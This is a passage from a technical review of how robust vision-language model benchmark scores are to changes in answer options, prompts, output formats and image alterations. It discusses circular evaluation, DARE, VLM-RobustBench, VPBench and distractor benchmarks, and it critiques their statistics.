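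On HRBench-4K, five of the 21 pairs of models ranked in a different order with answer options than without them, which is a large difference given that the questions were the same. But three of these five pairs involved LLaVA-OneVision, which averaged 55% with options and scored 13% without them.

The options can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Tinted Frames* (2026) asked models questions about everyday images from the GQA dataset, then took the questions each model had answered correctly in its own words and asked them again in yes/no or multiple-choice form. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each got more than 15% of these wrong the second time. This doesn't show that options make a model less accurate overall, because the test left out the questions that the model had first answered wrongly and might have answered correctly with options.

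## Changes to the answer options, the number of correct answers and the output format

The options in a multiple-choice question let a model answer in ways that have little to do with the image. It can favour a position, such as the first option, or a label, such as the letter A. It can also eliminate options. In the waiting-room item, a model that detects seven people but can't detect which of them are sitting can still rule out "7", because the question would be odd if everyone were seated.

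Some prompts encourage the model to answer by eliminating options. *SEAM* (2025), a benchmark that presents the same problems as images and as text, tells the model that exactly one option is correct. It also tells the model to guess if unsure, and to pick the closest option if none seems right.

Preferences for a position or label matter most when a model is uncertain of the answer. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) separated the effects of position and label by reversing the labels, so that the first option was D and the last was A. On easy questions, the models chose each letter about as often as it was correct. On hard questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B chose A too often whether A came first or last, so its preference was for the label. Another model favoured C under the normal labels and D when D came first, which suggests that both label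 and position affected it.

### Circular evaluation

Liu and colleagues designed MMBench's circular evaluation to counter such preferences. It gives credit only if a model answers correctly in every rotation of the options. In the waiting-room item, the correct answer "4" appears at B, then at A, D and C. A model that always answers A is right in one pass out of four and gets no credit. The letters stay in place while the options move, so the method counters both position and label preferences, but it can't show which of them a model has.

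Circular evaluation lowered scores substantially in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4V scored 85.1% on MMBench's development set when each question was asked once and 74.3% under circular evaluation. OpenFlamingo v2's score fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, so almost all of its correct answers had depended on the order of the options. The gap between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 widened from 2.1 to 4.7 points.

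Circular evaluation of a four-option question can take fewer than four passes, because the evaluator can stop after the first wrong answer. A model that guesses blindly needs only about 1.3 passes per question on average, but a model that is always right needs all four, so stopping early saves the fewest passes for the strongest models.

Like any worst-case score, circular evaluation becomes stricter as the number of variants grows, so questions with more options are harder to pass. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark on Japanese comics, has some questions with seven options. For questions with more than four options, it adds a second score, under which the model passes if its most common answer across the rotations is correct.

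Circular evaluation leaves several things untested:

- It uses only 4 of the 24 possible orders of four options. Apart from the break between the last option and the first, each option keeps the same neighbours.
- The wrong options stay the same, so a model can eliminate the same ones in every pass.
- The question, the image and the prompt layout don't change. Rosenthal and colleagues found that circular evaluation effectively removed the effect of option order, but their rank reversals between layouts occurred in spite of it.

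### Averaging over rotations

An evaluator can also use the rotations to correct a position preference. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, did this by averaging the scores that a model gives each option, which the model computes before it writes anything. Suppose the score of option $i$ at position $j$ is $c_i + b_j$, where $c_i$ depends on the option and $b_j$ on the position. Over $K$ rotations, each option appears once in every position, so its average score is

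$$\bar z_i = c_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} b_j.$$

The second term is the same for every option, so it can't affect which one scores highest.

For example, suppose a model gives "4" a score of 2.0, "3" a score of 1.5 and the other two options 0.5 each, and adds 1.0 to whichever option comes first. When "3" is first, it scores 2.5 and beats "4". In the other three rotations, "4" wins. After averaging, "4" has 2.25 and "3" has 1.75, so the model gets the item right. Under circular evaluation it gets no credit, because it failed one rotation. Averaging estimates how well the model would do without its preference for the first option, while circular evaluation shows that the preference can change the answer. A robustness benchmark needs to show this, since users normally ask a question only once.

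Real models fit the formula only roughly. In Zhang's main experiment, on four Qwen models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, reversing the options changed 30–45% of the answers on MMMU and 3.5–36% on the other datasets. Averaging reduced the frequency of these changes by a factor of 1.1 to 6.6. It also raised accuracy in 24 of 28 model-dataset combinations, though often by too little to be significant.

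Zhang also tried sorting the options alphabetically, which gives every evaluator the same order. This makes results reproducible, but it doesn't remove the position effect. On one dataset, a model's accuracy varied between 85.5% and 87.5% across rotations of the sorted list.

### Option order in stronger models

Stronger models are less sensitive to option order, but it still affects them. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It presented each question with the options in six different orders and counted how often a model's answer changed in at least one of them, judging by the content of the chosen option rather than its letter.

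On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 29% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash on 35%. Prompting the models to restate the problem in a standard form first did not lower either figure. On two text-only datasets, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 10% and 6% of the questions. This doesn't show that images cause the difference, because MathVision may also be harder for the model.

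Some of these changes are probably unrelated to order. When Paruchuri and colleagues ran the same order six times at temperature 0, the Gemini models' answers still varied. On the text-only dataset MMLU-Pro, between 51% and 75% of the measured instability remained after subtracting this randomness. They don't report a verified figure for MathVision, so the effect of order there is presumably smaller than the 29% and 35%, by an unknown amount.

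When the answer options are reordered, the changes in individual answers often cancel out in the average score. According to Zhang, a study of video questions by Zhu and colleagues found that reordering changed 41–66% of the answers but moved scores by at most 5.8 points. Comparisons between models can therefore still hold in a new order. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) rechecked six BLINK results in which a larger model had done worse than a smaller one. No reordering put the larger model ahead, but on a jigsaw task, reversing the order raised its score by 9 points and removed most of the difference.

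### How people wrote and checked DARE

Circular evaluation keeps the same four options throughout. Sterz and colleagues went further in *DARE*, which varies the set of options, the prompt, the output format and the number of correct answers. Its questions fall into five categories:

- Conditional counting asks for the number of objects that meet a condition, such as people who are sitting.
- Ordering asks where objects are in relation to each other. One question asks where some luggage is, and a wrong option is "In a luggage rack", which is where a model might expect it without looking.
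- Visual commonsense asks what a person marked with a box is probably thinking or about to do.
- Culture asks about holidays, dishes, objects and customs from communities that speak Chinese, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish or Indonesian.
- Trick questions target mistakes that GPT-4 and Gemini made when describing the image.

The researchers selected the images by hand, taking 500 from the photo collection COCO and the culture images from another dataset, MaRVL. They then paid people on the recruitment site Prolific to write the questions. Writers of culture questions had to be fluent in the relevant language. For counting questions, the writers supplied only a number, which the researchers turned into answer options using templates. For ordering, culture and trick questions, they wrote up to four correct and four incorrect options, so the researchers could draw different sets.

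Other annotators then checked the questions. For commonsense questions, all four options are supposed to be plausible, so the majority chose the most plausible one, even if the writer had intended another. The test set has 1,197 questions with one correct option, and its answers are private so that they don't end up in training data.

Sterz and colleagues measured human accuracy on 100 questions per category. The table compares this with the models' average accuracy over three prompts when they answered with an option letter.

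| Category | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLaVA 1.6 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 92% | 46% | 56% | 42% | 47% |
| Ordering | 96% | 53% | 72% | 49% | 59% |
| Commonsense | 70% | 63% | 61% | 51% | 61% |
| Culture | 82% | 78% | 84% | 72% | 79% |
| Trick | 92% | 54% | 70% | 52% | 60% |

Sterz and colleagues first posted the paper in September 2024, and much stronger ones have since superseded all four of these models. The results are useful for understanding the four axes, but they don't show how robust current models are.

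The scores for the trick category should be read with particular caution. Sterz and colleagues write that this category should only be used to compare models that did not help create it, yet they report scores for GPT-4 and Gemini.

### Three prompts

One of the three prompts was based on the standard MMLU prompt. Another asked the model to imagine being a student for whom the right answers were crucial, and the third was a factual description that shared little wording with the first. Sterz and colleagues argue that the prompts are equally difficult because they contain the same information.

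When the models answered with a letter, the standard deviation across the prompts was at most 11 points, for Gemini on ordering. It was much larger when LLaVA had to answer in JSON. The paper's text gives a maximum of 20.4 points, on counting, but its results table shows 23 for LLaVA on commonsense.

The prompts probably affected how LLaVA wrote its answer more than which option it favoured. On ordering questions, its standard deviation was 9 points when it wrote the letter of its answer, but only 2 when Sterz and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters.

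A small standard deviation is not always good, either. Idefics2's was zero in JSON because it scored 0% with every prompt.

### Three sets of options

In this test, each question came with three sets of four options, with one correct option per set, and a model had to answer correctly for all three sets. Sterz and colleagues highlight LLaVA's drop of 33.6 points on counting, scored by probabilities. As calculated earlier, independent errors would produce nearly the same drop.

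The losses on culture questions depended heavily on the output format. When Gemini wrote letters, its accuracy fell by 34.2 points, from 75.3% to 41.1%, slightly more than the highlighted maximum. In JSON, it fell by only 11.3 points, and Gemini got 76.6% of the questions right on all three sets. Idefics2 lost 32.7 points with written letters and 1.7 with probabilities. Both models evidently had much of the knowledge these questions require, and part of their apparent sensitivity to the options came from trouble producing or extracting a letter.

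This explanation doesn't work for counting, where the correct number stays the same in every set but its phrasing and the wrong options can change. On counting, Gemini lost 20.8 points when answering with letters and 23.6 when answering in JSON, and Idefics2 lost 26.0 points both with written letters and with probabilities. At least for these two models, rephrasing the options and changing the wrong ones lowered scores substantially.

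### Answers in JSON

In the JSON condition, the model had to return its letter inside a short structure with a field called "answer". GPT-4 and Gemini lost at most 2 points in any category, and GPT-4's culture score rose from 78% to 86%. LLaVA's commonsense score fell from 51% to 30%. Idefics2 scored 0% in all five categories because it never produced usable JSON.

Sterz and colleagues also tried three less common formats: CSV (comma-separated values), a list of the wrong options, and any English word that begins with the correct letter. LLaVA and Idefics2 scored 0% on all three. GPT-4 did better with CSV than with any earlier format in three of the five categories, but Gemini did badly with it. GPT-4 and Gemini both scored lower with the other two formats than with the earlier ones.

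One could object that failing to write JSON is a failure to follow instructions and has nothing to do with vision. Idefics2 got 59% of the ordering questions right when it could answer with a letter, and the photographs were the same when it had to write JSON. Results from MMBench also show that the two abilities are separate. Using simple rules, Liu and colleagues could extract a letter from over 99% of OpenFlamingo v2's answers, yet it was one of the least accurate models. The rules worked on only 65% of VisualGLM's answers, and using GPT-4 to interpret the rest raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 63.1%.

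Sterz and colleagues include the test because other software can only use an answer in the format it expects, and because a general-purpose model that understands a prompt should be able to answer in any format. They add that their prompt contains an example, so a person who had never heard of JSON could copy the format.

These are good reasons to test output formats, but they don't justify treating a 0% score as evidence about counting or spatial reasoning. Sterz and colleagues attribute the failures to training, which had taught LLaVA and Idefics2 to answer with a letter. A benchmark can measure format-following separately from task ability by publishing both the share of valid outputs and the accuracy on those outputs. Even then, the accuracy overstates a model's ability if the model produces valid JSON mostly on easy items.

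Asking for JSON can cause wrong answers as well as invalid output. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for JSON or similar formats substantially lowered the accuracy of six open-weight language models on text-only tasks. Most of the loss came from the instruction itself, before any software forced the output into a valid form. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the requested format recovered most of the loss. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing.

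The effect of the output format also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), JSON changed accuracy on easy mathematics problems by at most 4 points. On hard problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but JSON lowered the accuracy of the smaller Claude Haiku from 88.7% to 52.5% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. If the same is true of image tasks, testing output formats only on easy items would miss much of the effect. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), small Qwen models that reasoned in ordinary language before formatting their answers to a letter puzzle did at least as well in JSON as in plain text, which supports reasoning first as a remedy.

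Recent general-purpose VLMs usually produce output with valid syntax. In *From Pixels to Structure* (2026), which tests information extraction from documents, Gemma 3, Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL produced valid JSON in about 95–100% of cases. Some specialised document-reading models did much worse, even after extra training. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) reports syntax errors in at most 3.76% of outputs.

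*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that nearly all models can write valid JSON, but the best score for correct values inside it was 83.0% on text and 67.2% on images. The paper on plant simulations also cites a study in which models that had to fill in a fixed structure invented objects to do so, an error that a check for valid JSON would not catch.

Some recent benchmarks routinely use prompts that request JSON. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), a set of Korean medical exam questions, prompts for the answer letter in JSON and accepts small formatting errors. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), which covers charts and tables, has both a JSON prompt and a plain-text prompt. Evaluators with both kinds of prompt need only run them on the same items to test robustness to output format.

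### An unknown number of correct options

On the fourth axis, any number of the four options can be correct, including none. Sterz and colleagues grouped the results by the number of correct options, so that a model can't look competent by always answering "none". They left out commonsense questions, where the "correct" answer is only the most plausible one.

They also showed the model the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. The table gives the results for ordering, where an answer counts as correct only if the model is right about all four options.

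| | 0 correct | 1 correct | 2 correct | 3 correct | 4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 87% | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-4, options together | 17% | 33% | 21% | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one at a time | 72% | 28% | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini, options together | 24% | 50% | 39% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini, one at a time | 44% | 40% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| LLaVA, options together | 0% | 31% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
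| LLaVA, one at a time | 20% | 18% | 26% | 32% | 60% |
| Idefics2, options together | 0% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Idefics2, one at a time | 24% | 10% | 22% | 32% | 42% |

When given the options together, LLaVA and Idefics2 were almost never right unless exactly one option was correct. Sterz and colleagues suspect that training on ordinary multiple-choice questions taught these models to pick one option. Part of Gemini's difficulty seems to have been giving an empty answer. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, its accuracy on ordering questions with no correct option rose from 24% to 64%. Idefics2's rose only from 0% to 6%.

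One result in this test is almost certainly a scoring error. When Idefics2 had to answer in JSON, it scored 100% on questions with no correct option and 0% on all others, in every category. The scoring program probably parsed its unusable output as an empty list. An evaluator can avoid this by requiring models to answer "none" when no option is correct.

A critic could say that this axis measures difficulty rather than robustness, because the task is harder. Sterz and colleagues answer that a model should be able to adapt to changes in a task's structure. They also report human accuracy under the same conditions, so readers can account for the difficulty.

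Some ordering questions had exactly one correct option and changed only in whether the prompt revealed how many were correct. Human accuracy on these was 96% when people knew the number and 87% when they didn't, while GPT-4 and Gemini each lost about 20 points. Greater difficulty may therefore explain some of the models' loss but perhaps not all of it. The comparison is rough because the human samples are small and the option sets were not identical.

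Idefics2 lost only 7 points in this comparison, less than people did, because it kept picking one option, as its scores with two or more correct options show. Its small drop is therefore not evidence that it is the most robust model. The critic is therefore mostly right. An unknown number of correct options makes a useful separate test, but including it in worst-case accuracy would mix the effects of a harder task with those of a new presentation.

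In the ordering results from Sterz and colleagues, judging each option separately raised every model's average over the five groups, for example from 28% to 46% for Gemini. But all four models got worse on questions with exactly one correct option, although Sterz and colleagues write that performance improved across the board. They also report an F1 score, which here gives partial credit for finding some of the correct options. With separate judgments, the F1 score was higher than the model's best result in any output format in 9 of 16 combinations of model and category, and lower in 7. The largest fall was GPT-4's on counting, from 62% to 38%.

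Zhang found a similar disadvantage in newer models on questions with one correct option. Scoring each option separately and choosing the highest was usually less accurate than showing the options together and averaging over rotations. The loss was 5.8 points on MMMU and tended to grow with the number of options. This is likely because the other options contain information. For example, "4" is easier to judge next to "3" and "5" than alone. Scoring options separately prevents any effect of option order but also removes this information, so the scores from the two methods aren't interchangeable.

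## Changes to the image that leave the answer the same

An evaluator can change an image in many more ways than a question or a list of options. Most of the changes that researchers have tested fall into four groups. Take the waiting-room photograph again, in which four of the seven people are seated. Each group includes changes that leave the answer at four:

- Degradation makes the picture harder to see, through noise, blur, darkness or JPEG compression.
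- Changes to geometry and resolution rotate, stretch or resize the picture, or alter the position or size of an object in it.
- Added marks go on top of the picture. Examples are a watermark, a border, or a dot that shows which object the question is about.
- Irrelevant content has a meaning of its own but nothing to do with the question, such as a poster on the wall with a large "9" on it.

Tests now exist for all four groups of changes, and in most of them a few changes cause most of the drop in scores. However, some of the largest published drops probably come from changes that removed the evidence needed to answer the question or altered the correct answer.

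### Blur, noise and distortion

The broadest test of the first two groups is VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues published in March 2026. It has 49 kinds of change. Seven, such as mirroring the picture or removing its colour, are either on or off, and the other 42 come in three strengths, which makes 133 settings. The researchers applied every setting to 869 items from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, without changing the text. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results come from the nine models that answer directly, without reasoning at length first.

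Most mild changes barely affected scores on MMBench, lowering them by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and change. But mild glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while reducing the brightness to a tenth lowered them by only 1.6. The 1.6 is uncertain because the paper also reports that the same darkening lowered scores by 4.0 points for the Qwen models alone, which is more than the share of right answers it says they lost. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

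The table shows their average losses on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the families.

| Change | Qwen3-VL: mild | medium | strong | InternVL3.5: mild | medium | strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shot noise (grain) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
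| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |

Glass blur is the only change here that did less harm as it got stronger, possibly because of how it works. The usual version swaps neighbouring pixels at random and then smooths the result, and the amount of smoothing is the only parameter Saxena and colleagues list. If the swapping was the same at all three strengths, the "mild" version was the most jumbled, because it had the least smoothing to hide the swaps. The 8-point loss would still be real, but it would be surprising partly because of the label "mild".

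They also found that a stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, and they take this as further evidence that strength doesn't predict difficulty. But if a change has no effect at any strength, its losses at the three strengths come out in random order, and five of the six possible orders would count as such a case. Since so many of the changes were nearly harmless, chance could account for many of these cases.

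The differences between model families were clearer. Strong noise and pixelation hurt the InternVL3.5 models more than twice as much as the Qwen3-VL models. The number of parameters mattered less than the family. The smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, each had a severe failure in 3.8% of the settings, compared with 9.8% and 9.0% for the smallest and largest InternVL3.5 models.

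Scores fell less on MMMU-Pro, where even the worst setting lowered each model's score by only 5.6 to 14.5 points. Removing the images altogether lowered scores by only about 12 points on average, so blurring them could not have much effect, and the smaller drops don't show that the models see these images better.

### The 34-point loss

Upsampling causes the largest drop in scores in VLM-RobustBench, a result its abstract highlights. Enlarging the images by a factor of six lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 26 to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as a weakness to resampling, which means computing new pixels when an image changes size. If they are right, this is a serious problem, because nearly all software that prepares images for a VLM resamples them.

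But enlarging a picture doesn't remove anything from it. Shrinking does, and shrinking the pictures to 15% of their size lowered the four families' scores by only 5 to 10 points on average. Gemma 3's result is even harder to explain, because it normally resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels. The model should receive almost the same input from an enlarged copy as from the original, yet its score fell by 32 points.

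One possible explanation is that the software enlarged each picture and then cropped it back to its original size. The three strengths enlarge by factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, so cropping would leave 44%, 11% and 3% of the picture. Losses of about 3, 16 and 31 points are roughly what one would expect from removing that much of the scene. This is a conjecture, because the paper describes the operation only as interpolation. Until someone checks it by looking at a few of the altered images, the 34 points are poor evidence that models can't handle resized pictures.

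Elastic distortion, which warps a picture as if it were printed on rubber, lowered scores by about 25 points at full strength. Here too, without human scores on the same images, we can't tell how many of the questions were still answerable.

### Flips, colours and covered areas

Flipping the picture vertically lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded changes caused at full strength. Saxena and colleagues call the flip trivial and infer that VLMs have strong priors about which way is up. They may well be right, but the flip also swaps "above" and "below", just as mirroring swaps left and right, so it has the problem with the answer key described earlier. It also makes text in the picture hard to read, for people as well as models.

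Several other changes in the set also don't always preserve the answer. Like inverting the colours, shifting the hue or swapping colour channels can change the answer to a question about colour, and removing the colour makes such a question unanswerable. Rotating the image by 30 degrees can change which way an arrow points. A block that covers the middle of the image may hide the object that the question is about.

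The MMBench category with the largest average loss was image style, where the model has to identify, for example, whether a picture is a photograph or a painting. A photograph with inverted colours, or with only four levels of brightness per colour, arguably has a different style, so the correct answer may have changed.

JPEG compression, borders and mild noise are much safer, because they leave the answer the same for almost any question. For flips and colour changes, an evaluator has to check each question. For strong blur, distortion and covered areas, the evaluator has to test the altered images on people, as Hu and colleagues did. A benchmark that included these checks would probably show smaller losses than VLM-RobustBench, but readers could attribute those losses to the models.

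### Markers drawn on the image

Some benchmarks use images with marks drawn on them to show which part a question is about. In BLINK's relative-depth task, two points are labeled A and B, and the model has to say which is closer to the camera. In its correspondence task, one image has a marked reference point, and the model has to find the matching point among those marked in a second image.

BLINK's markers vary in style, and Feng and colleagues noticed that changing a marker from red to blue changed a model's score. To study this, they built VPBench, published in December 2025. It has the same two tasks but takes its pictures from two larger datasets, which gives it 35,088 marked images, compared with 224 items in BLINK. The default marker is a small red circle with its label above it. The 16 alternatives differ in colour, shape, size or label, but they mark the same points, so the correct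 answer doesn't change.

The tests covered nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. The choice of marker changed accuracy on the same questions by up to 21%. On the depth task, Llama 4 Scout scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers and lower with blue ones. On the correspondence task, smaller label text lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by more than 10% and dropped the model from third place to sixth. Changes to the label generally had the largest effects. No style was best or worst for every model, so evaluators can't solve the problem by choosing a particular marker.

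Feng and colleagues also show how someone could manipulate a leaderboard this way. With the default marker, the small open-weight model InternVL3-8B scored 76.5% on BLINK's depth task and came fourth. With square markers, it fell to 63.5% and eighth place. With larger label text, it rose to third, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The published scores are consistent with a test of 85 questions. If so, InternVL3-8B got a net 11 fewer questions right with the squares, which is a large drop even given that the researchers picked this style for its effect. With the larger text, it got one more right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got one fewer. So InternVL3-8B's fall to eighth place may reflect a real weakness, but its rise above Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be due to chance.

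To compare the effect of markers with the luck of which questions are in the test, they use the ratio of variances described earlier, in which a value of 1 means that the marker matters as much as the choice of items. It has a simple approximate form. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $f$ the share of items that switch between right and wrong when the marker changes. For a small net change in accuracy,

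$$R \approx \frac{f}{a(1-a)}.$$

At an accuracy of 75%, $R$ reaches 1 when about 19% of the items switch between right and wrong. A marker that turns 3% of the items from right to wrong and none from wrong to right has an $R$ of only 0.16, while one that turns 11% wrong and 8% right has an $R$ of 1, even though both lower accuracy by 3 points.

### Small tests and compressed images

Rankings on these tasks can also change with the choice of questions, even when the images are unaltered. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random tests from VPBench, each with 100 questions, about the size of a BLINK task. The order of the models varied widely from test to test. When they did the same with MME, an older benchmark that has no markers and relies more on general knowledge, the scores varied much less.

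Sampling error explains at least part of this contrast. On 100 questions, the standard error of a score is 5 points for a model that is right half the time and 3 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Feng and colleagues point out that models score further from the maximum on tasks like BLINK's. Suppose two models would score 50% and 53% on the full set of questions. If their errors are unrelated, the weaker one will come out ahead on about a third of the 100-question tests. Such swaps happen because the test is too small to separate the two models, and they are not a sign that either model is fragile.

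Evaluators often compress images without thinking of it as part of the test. Feng and colleagues saved the images from BLINK's depth task at JPEG quality 90, 80 and 70 as well as the default. People can hardly see differences in this range, but the ranking of the nine models changed considerably, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro changed position. On MME, only one pair of models swapped places.

In VLM-RobustBench, much heavier compression, at quality 20, lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than a point. The two results are compatible because Feng and colleagues report ranks for this experiment, and when several models are within one or two answers of each other, a few changed answers can reorder them. Judging the depth of two points may also require finer detail than most MMBench questions do. Compression therefore has little effect on a model's average score but can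 change the order of closely ranked models on a small test. Feng and colleagues recommend fixing the JPEG quality or using a lossless format. They also suggest that benchmark makers publish the images without markers, along with the coordinates of the points, so that others can draw different markers.

### Where an object is and how large

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the position, size, angle and background of a single object, whereas the changes so far apply to the whole picture or add something on top of it. They tested 21 models on their benchmark, V2R-Bench, which has 428,000 images. The two basic tasks are to name an object from 90 categories and to identify which of eight directions an arrow points in.

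Object size had the clearest effect. The accuracy of LLaVA, an open-weight model, fell steadily as the object shrank, until the object took up about a tenth of the picture's width and height. Below that, accuracy stayed at its minimum. In a picture of 336 by 336 pixels, such an object is about 34 pixels wide, or less than two and a half of the patches described earlier. Fan and colleagues compare this limit to those of human eyesight. Knowing the limit helps when choosing a resolution, but shrinking an object much further removes the evidence needed to answer the question.

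Position mattered too. Several models unexpectedly did better with objects near the edge of the picture than with objects in the centre. Llama 3.2 11B recognised 35.9% of the arrows near the edge and 27.2% of those in the centre. For other models the difference was negligible. LLaVA-1.6, for example, named 1.95% of the objects near the edge and 1.94% of those in the centre.

Many of these models could hardly do the task. GPT-4o was the best at naming objects in varying positions, with 31.5% accuracy, and most of the others were below 10%. Such low accuracy makes it hard to judge their robustness. The benchmark's consistency score is 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across the variants, so a model that is always wrong gets a perfect score. Phi-3-Vision, for example, has a combined robustness score of 96.8 out of 100 for object position, but its accuracy is 1.5%.

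Rotating an arrow changes the correct answer, so the orientation results for arrows do not measure robustness to changes that leave the answer the same. In the main results table, two unrelated models, InternVL-Mono and Llama 3.2 11B, have matching accuracies in every one of the eight columns. This is almost certainly an error, and it makes the other figures in the table less trustworthy.

### Distracting content

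A model may identify everything in a picture and still base its answer on the wrong part. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* tests this with Distract-Bench, a benchmark published in June 2026. The benchmark began with 800 questions from MMMU and two mathematics benchmarks. For 100 of them, people designed an addition to the picture that was true, plausible and irrelevant to the question. GPT-5.5 then used these as examples to write editing instructions for the rest, and an image generator made the edits. Human experts checked every edited picture and kept 506.

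Extra training in reasoning made models easier to distract. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points when the distractors were present, while five versions that other developers had trained to reason at length lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0. The second comparison is weaker because those are net losses of only about 6 and 20 answers.

Under ordinary degradation, by contrast, the reasoning models kept about the same share of their accuracy as the models they came from, across eight benchmarks and 20 kinds of corruption. To rule out a difference in the questions, the researchers repeated the comparison on the 506 items in Distract-Bench. The reasoning models kept an average of 1.3 points more of their accuracy than the original models with corrupted pictures, but 5.0 points less with distractors. So distraction appears to be a separate weakness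 that a test with only blur and noise would miss.

The written answers support this, since every model mentioned the distractor more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did so in 68% of its wrong answers and 32% of its right ones. This doesn't prove that the distractor caused the errors, because a model that can't solve a problem may list whatever else is in the picture. The image generator may also have slightly altered other details. Testing the models on copies redrawn by the same software with nothing added would be a useful control.

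Distractors can also come as separate images or as text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (not the group behind MMBench) added both to school science questions in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (AAAI 2026). Their benchmark, I-ScienceQA, has 8,100 items. Some contain an unrelated picture, such as a landscape or abstract art. Others contain an irrelevant or misleading hint, such as the statement that the Earth is flat.

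Adding an unrelated picture usually lowered scores only slightly. On questions that had no picture of their own, GPT-4o lost 0.5 points and InternVL2-8B lost 1.0 when one was added. The largest loss was 5.9 points, for a model with only 1 billion parameters. Irrelevant hints lowered most models' scores more, and InternVL2-2B lost 9.1 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that text distracts VLMs more than images do.

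That conclusion may hold only for this kind of question. When they repeated the experiment on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the order reversed for two of the three models they describe. Qwen2-VL lost 5.1 points to added text and 10.2 to an unrelated picture, and LLaVA lost 2.1 and 8.6. This is probably because RealWorldQA questions depend on the photograph, so a second picture interferes with the model's use of it, whereas many science questions can be answered without a picture.

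Two other problems make the I-ScienceQA results hard to interpret. Three models gained more than 6 points when an unrelated picture appeared next to the original one, which no theory of distraction predicts. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that some models had trained on the dataset the questions came from. Those models may have remembered answers, which would make them look more robust than they are.

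### Proposed causes

Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur and distortion do so much harm because the vision encoder cuts the picture into patches. Both swap or shift pixels, which breaks up the arrangement of shapes within a patch, so the encoder gets patches unlike any in its training data. Noise and darkness leave that arrangement intact. This is still a hypothesis, because they did not compare encoders with different patches.

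In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) did make such a comparison, but only for models that match pictures with captions. These models often serve as the vision encoder in a VLM, but they can't answer questions themselves. Smaller patches helped in some of the six fields tested, which included satellite and medical images, but not in all. ALIGN, whose encoder doesn't use patches, was the least robust of the three main models. Patches are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though ALIGN also differs from the other two in its training data.

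Resizing an image before it reaches the model may discard the detail that a question depends on. The LLaVA results for small objects and the sensitive rankings in the compression test fit this explanation. Koddenbrock and colleagues found that a higher input resolution helped in some fields but not in others. None of the studies in this section kept a question-answering model fixed and varied only the resizing method, so it is unknown how much of the damage comes from resizing. Such an experiment would take little compute, since it requires no training.

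Fan and colleagues tested whether information gets lost in the projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model. They trained a simple classifier to read an arrow's direction from the image vectors before and after the projector. For LLaVA-1.6, accuracy fell from 91% to 21%, so the projector had either lost most of this information or made it much harder to read. For Qwen2-VL, the classifier was 100% accurate in both places. Yet Qwen2-VL itself recognised only 40% of the arrows when their position varied, so the information evidently reached its language model but wasn't used.

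Feng and colleagues suspect that some models have learned to look for red circles because red markers are so common, but they did not test this. Fan and colleagues tried additional training on varied pictures, which helped only a little, and concluded that the architecture is at fault. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they also say they probably used too little training data.

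Liu and colleagues had more success by training LLaVA-7B on examples with distractions, which raised its score from 51.5% to 64.6% on new items with an unrelated picture. The gain may partly reflect practice with science questions. Testing the model on items without distractions would show whether it does.

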